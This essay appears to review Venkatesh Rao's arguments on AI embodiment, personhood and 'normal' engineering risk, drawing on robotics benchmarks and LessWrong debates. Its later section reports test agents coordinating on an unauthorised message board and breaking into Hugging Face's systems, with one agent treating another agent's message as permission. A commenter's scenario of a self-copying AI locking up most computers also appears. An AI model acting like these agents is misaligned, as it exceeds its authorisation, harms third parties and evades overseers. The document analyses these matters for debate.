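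Rao's exception for AlphaGo Zero is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, because the program has no body to look after. He had also dismissed Go as a closed world with no gap between map and territory, yet he argues that learning to tell the two apart is part of how a child comes to have experience.

If Go is worldlike enough for Rao to make an exception of AlphaGo Zero, his reasoning applies about as well to current language models such as GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the goal by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned these games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. These results don't show that Astra experiences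 anything.

Rao uses AlphaGo Zero as the starting point for a sketch of how someone might build an AI that deserves special fear. They would feed it vast amounts of structured sensory data until it developed a self, increase its abilities, and wait for it to become "superevil" or at least "superindifferent to us". Then there might be a coherent alignment problem. He thinks reaching that point is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

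He gives a single estimate for the whole chain, so readers can't tell which link he doubts. Steven Byrnes replied that if AI needs a body, people will build it one. Gathering the data is now routine in robotics. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist explains that somebody steers a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers then train a model on the demonstrations. He had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert keys and spread peanut butter, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with vision alone.

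Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### Competence and experience

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests models by giving them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice runs, from which it may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always succeeded at playing the melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. Every model did badly at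 housework. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. With direct control of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, the best model completed 5.5% of its tasks. Models did much better when they only supervised a separate pretrained network that handled the movements.

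A language model may not learn how to handle objects from text alone. In RoboColiseum, another simulated contest, one model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the pot by the handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The model could follow the advice but had not come up with it unprompted. The language models in this contest beat specialised robot systems at spatial understanding but lost to one of them at general manipulation.

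All of this is evidence of competence. Testing for experience by Rao's standard would mean looking for the elements of a child's self, some of which a test can at least approximate. Berman and colleagues had models steer a four-legged robot through gaps of varying width to see whether the models knew the robot's dimensions. In another task, a model explored an arena and then answered questions about the layout from memory. They report that models still fail at tasks that require a stable spatial memory or keeping track of their own position. The models' maps of themselves and the world are therefore unreliable at best.

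Better maps wouldn't prove that a robot has experience, though. A robot vacuum cleaner can store a floor plan and allow for its own width, but few people think it feels anything. In Rao's story, robot B could behave much like A and still be a zombie. If that is possible, no score on a robot test could prove that a machine has experience. Nor could a low score prove that it has none, since Rao says he would be content with a mentally impaired robot salamander.

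### Personhood from text alone

Rao changed part of his view after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, unsettled its first users. In *Text is All You Need*, Rao (2023) argues that digested text is enough to produce personhood, which he defines narrowly as "the capacity to see and be seen". Something has personhood if people sincerely treat it as a person and feel that it treats them as one. The volleyball that Tom Hanks talks to in *Cast Away* doesn't qualify, because at some level he knows he is pretending. Some of Sydney's users couldn't help responding to it as a person.

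Rao compares chatbots to actors. Agatha Christie wrote a rather cartoonish Hercule Poirot, and David Suchet turned her text into a character viewers believe in, partly through tricks such as clenching a penny between his buttocks to get the walk right. Rao adds that when he met people he had known only through their online writing, they were usually much as he had imagined.

In 2022 Rao said that a word like "intelligence" needs an entity that there is something it is like to be. A year later he said that personhood requires neither a body nor consciousness, and he treated the ability to think as roughly equivalent to personhood. This is a real concession, because it allows that software trained on text can think without being such an entity. He did not extend the concession to AI risk, and still considered LessWrong's way of talking about alignment "not even wrong".

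Rao also thinks the body matters. He argues that personhood is only part of being, and that text can't supply doubt. To doubt, a creature must be aware that its words might not match the world, which requires something besides words. Rao points out that a grain of sand contains far more data than all the text online, and that people know much more than they can say. He compares the doubt chatbots expressed in the transcripts he had read to a colour-blind person's clever descriptions of colours. One reader replied that it would be fairly easy to build a chatbot that convinces people it is full of doubt.

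Robot tests can measure a practical form of doubt, which is noticing that an action has failed or will fail. Berman and colleagues found that newer models are better at recognising when a movement proposed by the pretrained network will fail. In one task, a model has to see from a camera image that its robot hasn't turned far enough, and correct the turn. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher on this task than Opus 4.6.

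Such corrections depend on contact with the world, as Rao would expect. 华尔街见闻 describes tests in which a model's success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% when testers stopped telling it how far its robot's movements had deviated from its commands. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. But this contact was a stream of measurements, which the model could use without having a body it cared about.

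## Whether advanced AI is an ordinary engineering risk

Steven Byrnes asked Rao what would follow if he were right about bodies. Suppose researchers train AIs in robot bodies, and these AIs can plan, invent and get things done as people do. Byrnes asked whether Rao thinks that nobody will ever build them, that they won't want to crush humanity, or that they won't be able to. He admitted on LessWrong that he had only skimmed the essay, and guessed that Rao would say they won't be able to. Another reader posted the question under the essay for him, because only paying subscribers could comment there.

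Rao's reply mostly confirms the guess. He still thought the route he had sketched, through worldlike training, involved many very unlikely steps, though he granted that "forever" is a long time. But if somebody did build an AI with full SIILTBness, he thought it would automatically have properties that make it a normal engineering risk. Aligning it would be more like "aligning" with sharks or the COVID-19 virus. He argued that reality limits what an agent can do, and that more computing power doesn't remove the limit. A machine with 100 times as much computation as a person would not be 100 times as good at acting in the world. Rao thinks the returns level off and that humans are already close to the limit.

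Rao's comparison of AI to sharks and viruses is less reassuring than it sounds, because COVID-19 killed millions of people and Rao himself remarks that humanity isn't doing great against viruses. This is consistent with his view, since he never claimed that normal risks are small. But the AI in Byrnes's question can make plans, unlike sharks and viruses. Rao also doesn't explain why having experiences should make a machine easier to manage. His answer therefore depends on the claim that no machine could be much more capable than people.

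### How close people are to the ceiling

Rao gives no formula, but a toy curve with invented numbers shows what he has in mind. Let an agent's ability to act in the world be

A = c / (c + k)

where c is its computing power, with a human at c = 1, and k is a constant that sets how quickly the returns fall off. However large c becomes, A never reaches 1. If humans are already at 90% of the maximum, k is 1/9. An agent with 100 times the computation then scores about 0.999 instead of 0.9, a gain of only 11%.

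The gain depends on where humans start. If they are at 10% of the maximum, k is 9, and the same hundredfold increase takes the score from 0.1 to about 0.92, a ninefold gain. Rao's one piece of evidence for putting humans near the top is that evolution perhaps hasn't produced anything smarter. But an animal with a bigger brain needs more food, and its birth is harder. Evolution may have stopped because of those limits, which don't apply to a data centre.

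Even the 11% could matter a great deal. Suppose A is the chance of getting one step of a plan right, and the plan has twenty steps that must all succeed. An agent with an A of 0.9 completes the plan about 12% of the time, while one with an A of 0.999 completes it about 98% of the time. So a limit on how well an agent can perform single actions doesn't by itself tightly limit what it can achieve with a long series of them.

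Readers on LessWrong wanted Rao to say where the limit was. One asked why an AI could beat every human at chess but not at politics, war or conquest. Another asked whether a single program could play superhuman chess, drive a million miles without an accident, prove the Riemann hypothesis and build a billion-dollar startup. This commenter thought a sceptic could at least make a clear prediction, such as that no AI will do all four with less than a certain amount of computing power. Rao's reply to Byrnes contains no such figure.

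The four feats don't all test Rao's ceiling equally well. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Rao could treat mathematics as a closed world, as he treats Go, because a computer can check a proof line by line without looking at anything outside it. His claim was about agents finding their way through a world that keeps surprising them, so driving and business would be better tests. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows his claim, and a result proved in a closed world can still affect the open one. For example, banks and governments protect their messages with codes that are safe only as long as certain mathematical problems stay hard.

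### Copies that work together

One critic in the comments under Rao's essay thought the ceiling hardly mattered. The critic said that ordinary people can't take over the US government because they can't organise enough others without getting arrested, not because they aren't smart enough. An AI wouldn't have this problem, the critic argued, since it could copy itself and work with the copies. The critic claimed that even a copy of the critic's own mind, given a laptop and a company's cloud account, could do enormous damage just by multiplying.

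The critic described an AI that did only what human hackers already do, but faster, and locked up the data on most of the world's computers. The critic meant this as a lower bound on what could go wrong and wanted to avoid anything that sounded like science fiction. Rao replied that everything in the scenario was well within the history of normal engineering risk management, and compared it to reactor meltdowns and toxic leaks. The critic answered that people survive a meltdown and then decide what to do differently, whereas nobody could simply write an incident report after nearly all computing had stopped.

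Rao thinks such stories rely far too heavily on phrases like "instant self-replication." People picture machines spreading through the universe like bacteria in a petri dish, but he says runaway growth is harder than that in reality. This is a good objection for robots, because somebody has to mine the metal and build the factories. It is weaker for software, which needs only computers that already exist. Byrnes had anticipated the point, arguing that an AI trained in a robot body could presumably copy its mind into a virtual body in a simulated environment, where computing power would be its only limit.

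The critic also needs to support the claim that copies coordinate perfectly. Copies given different tasks soon have different information, and all copies share any built-in mistake.

### What makes a risk normal

The LessWrong response post pointed out that Rao never defines a "normal" engineering risk and that his examples have little in common. Bridges mostly fail one at a time. Thermostats are simple, and engineers have long experience of how they go wrong. Nuclear weapons are far more dangerous, but people decide where to aim them. None of these technologies tries to deceive its users.

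The post describes trading algorithms as the closest match to advanced AI. Even senior managers at a trading firm often can't see how it reaches its decisions. Contracts and shared collateral tie firms together, so one firm's failure can spread unexpectedly to others, and the public may pay for it for years, as it did after 2008. Traders' bonuses also depend on measurable results, which tempts them to improve the measurement at the expense of what it is meant to measure. The post predicts that companies will deploy AI just as widely, under similar pressure, and says that AIs that closely resemble one another might collude easily.

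This argument makes a good case that ordinary methods can fail, but a weaker one that AI is special. Rao had put trading algorithms on his list of normal risks, so he could accept every parallel and conclude that AI needs better regulation, like that used in finance, and no new discipline of alignment.

The post also says it is at least possible that there would be no second chance, because the first seriously misaligned AGI would already be in use too widely for anyone to undo the damage. It concedes that nuclear weapons might share this feature. It adds that governments would have to act before experts agreed there was a problem, and compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when countries had to coordinate under great uncertainty. It also predicts that companies that profit from weak rules will resist stronger ones.

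*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a better-developed case for treating AI as an ordinary technology. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but over decades, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. Adaptation is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. They also argue that capability is different from power. People can build a very capable system without giving it the authority to do harm, and companies can limit what it may access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off. They regard a model that deceives its developers as an engineering problem, though an important one.

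Narayanan and Kapoor also believe in something like Rao's ceiling, but they make specific predictions about it. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions can be tested, which makes them more useful than a general remark that reality is difficult.

Their argument is reassuring only if developers can keep capable systems under control while the rest of society adapts. Slow adoption offers little protection if a system first causes trouble inside the company that built it.

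### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Chinese business commentary *阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026) notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic loss was negligible.

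Security specialists tended to see a failure of ordinary precautions. Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer, argued that OpenAI had put unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards into a poorly isolated environment and had not monitored them properly. She thought calling the agents "rogue" could hide these failures. If she is right, the remedy is the kind of engineering Rao had in mind in 2022.

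Others saw the misalignment they had been expecting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that for months OpenAI trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the break-in. He says many people became far more alarmed, and were right to, given what they had believed before. But his reasons for alarm include poor supervision and a poor safety culture as well as the difficulty of alignment, so his reading overlaps with Khlaaf's.

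Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied that the incident was one company's failure. According to 锦缎, he said similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He estimated that within six to twelve months, equally misaligned agents could take over the whole internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. 锦缎 takes his safety reasons seriously but notes that he called for a slowdown just before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when its growth was slowing. His estimate is a forecast, and after the actual break-in OpenAI and everyone else still had a second chance.

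### Rao's reading of the incident

Rao discusses the dispute in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*, which comes from an AI-assisted section of his newsletter and is therefore a less certain guide to his views than the essays he writes without AI. Walter Mitty, a daydreamer in a James Thurber story, passes a hospital and imagines himself as a great surgeon. The essay uses his name for a mistake in which a real clue reminds people of a familiar story, and they then treat details from that story as if they had observed them.

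The essay finds this mistake in the agents themselves. They had a real clue about how the test worked, but wrongly inferred from it that the scoring system would examine how they had reached their answers, and they organised a great deal of work around that belief. In another case, an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and harmful. Then a second agent posted a message telling the others to go ahead, and the first took this as permission.

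According to Rao, human commentators made the same mistake. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a civilisation and compared one of them to Philip of Macedon. Later agents did build on messages that earlier ones had left, but Patel added loyalty, excitement and death by telling this as a historical epic. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to the anthropomorphism. Rao agrees with him about feelings but calls anthropomorphism an "insufficient criticism". A comparison with people can accurately describe a real pattern, but it misleads when someone infers further human qualities from it without evidence.

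This is a considerable change from 2022, when Rao took the projection of human traits to be the source of special fears of AI. The essay now separates three things that such talk tends to run together:

- goal autonomy, or inventing an independent final goal, which nobody has demonstrated
- planning autonomy, which clearly occurred
- organisational autonomy, which appears to have occurred to a significant degree

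None of these requires the agents to have experiences. According to the essay, something about the incident also appears "genuinely novel", because short-lived agents had acquired something like a history.

The lack of goal autonomy is only partly reassuring. In Cotra's story about Alex, the system becomes dangerous without inventing a goal of its own. It pursues the reward it was trained to pursue, but by means its developers would never have approved.

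The incident also gives the copying argument some support. METR judged that comparable agents working alone would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones, so a group can achieve more through numbers and communication without any individual becoming more capable. But the agents' coordination was flawed, since they spread a false theory along with their discoveries. METR also relied heavily on AI models to analyse the records, and warned that these often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. This may have made the group look more impressive than it was.

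Rao criticises both camps. He says that Mowshowitz fits the evidence too easily into an existing theory, treating it as confirmed both when the agents reasoned correctly and when they were wrong about something they might reasonably have expected. Against the other camp, he says that ordinary security flaws don't prove that the agents' organisation was ordinary, just as being made of chemicals doesn't make an ant trail a chemical spill.

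The essay proposes an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would fix the security mistakes, give a large population of agents a safe way to share messages, and set them difficult independent tasks. If the agents organised themselves again, bad security would explain the escape but not the group behaviour. The essay also asks people who share the alignment researchers' view what observations would count against it. That request assumes the view is testable, whereas in 2022 Rao had called such fears too badly posed to be true or false.

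The essay restates the old lucky spear argument using Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", in which a robot runs a solar power station perfectly while worshipping its energy converter as a god. The essay suggests that alignment researchers may likewise recommend excellent precautions for partly mistaken reasons. It warns that security experts' precautions could also work even if their explanation is incomplete.

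### The essays of autumn 2026

Rao kept some of his old complaints in the essays he published under his own name that autumn. In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Rao (2026) still calls "super" and "general" vague and ill-posed, and compares them to the epicycles astronomers once added to save an Earth-centred model of the heavens. He thinks people argue about whether AI will be good or bad before they have worked out what it is.

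Rao bases his own proposal on the origin of complex cells about two billion years ago. One simple cell entered a permanent partnership with a bacterium, which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell with energy. During the same transition, the genetic material became enclosed in a nucleus. Rao suggests that AI could now become the nucleus of human culture, with people as its mitochondria. He says this is neither obviously good nor obviously bad.

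The mitochondria metaphor fits poorly with the idea that AI brings no new kind of risk. Nobody thinks bridges or X-ray software might reorganise human culture on this scale. Mitochondria can also no longer live independently, so readers who worry about losing control to AI may find the comparison alarming.

Rao has also changed his tone about the internet. In 2022 he called it a junk heap that wasn't about the world in any coherent way. He now describes it as a planetary accumulation of human thought and part of the environment in which AI developed. On this view, AI isn't an alien intelligence, because it came out of human culture and still depends on it. That may count against stories about machines with wholly foreign minds, but it doesn't rule out dangerous AI, since people raised in the same culture also deceive and harm one another.

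Rao also joined the debate about slowing AI down. On September 12, Amodei called for companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. A day later, Rao posted *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), which O'Reilly republished. Its subtitle is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Even someone with no special fear of AI could accept this reason for pacing, since it presents going slowly as a way to get further sooner.

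His quarrel with the people who do have such fears has become more political. *EA Safety* (2026) is about what Rao calls the EA formation, a loose network that includes effective altruists, rationalists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry. He has friends in it, and for years he was content to tease them. Now he thinks it has become too powerful to ignore and needs checks and balances. He accuses its members of expressing doubt only within their own model. In his view, they will readily say they are 60% confident instead of 80%, but find it hard to admit that people from another discipline or moral tradition might see something their framework can't represent.

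Some of this criticism applies to Rao's reply to Byrnes. He was unsure how likely embodied AI was, but much less doubtful about the framework he used to classify any such AI as a normal risk. Even if the network has too much influence, it could still be right about misalignment.

In *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026), Rao turns to fears about work and status. Before capitalism, he says, European rulers thought of wealth as a fixed stock of land and precious metal, so one country could gain only at another's expense. He thinks people who panic about AI make the same mistake about intelligence. Most people once worked on farms, and they didn't become useless when machines and better methods replaced them. Rao can barely keep a houseplant alive, but he eats better than an early modern peasant. In the same way, he thinks, most people might enjoy far more intelligence than they produce. This is a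 hopeful answer to those fears, but it doesn't help with Byrnes's question, because people would still need to make abundant intelligence do what they want.
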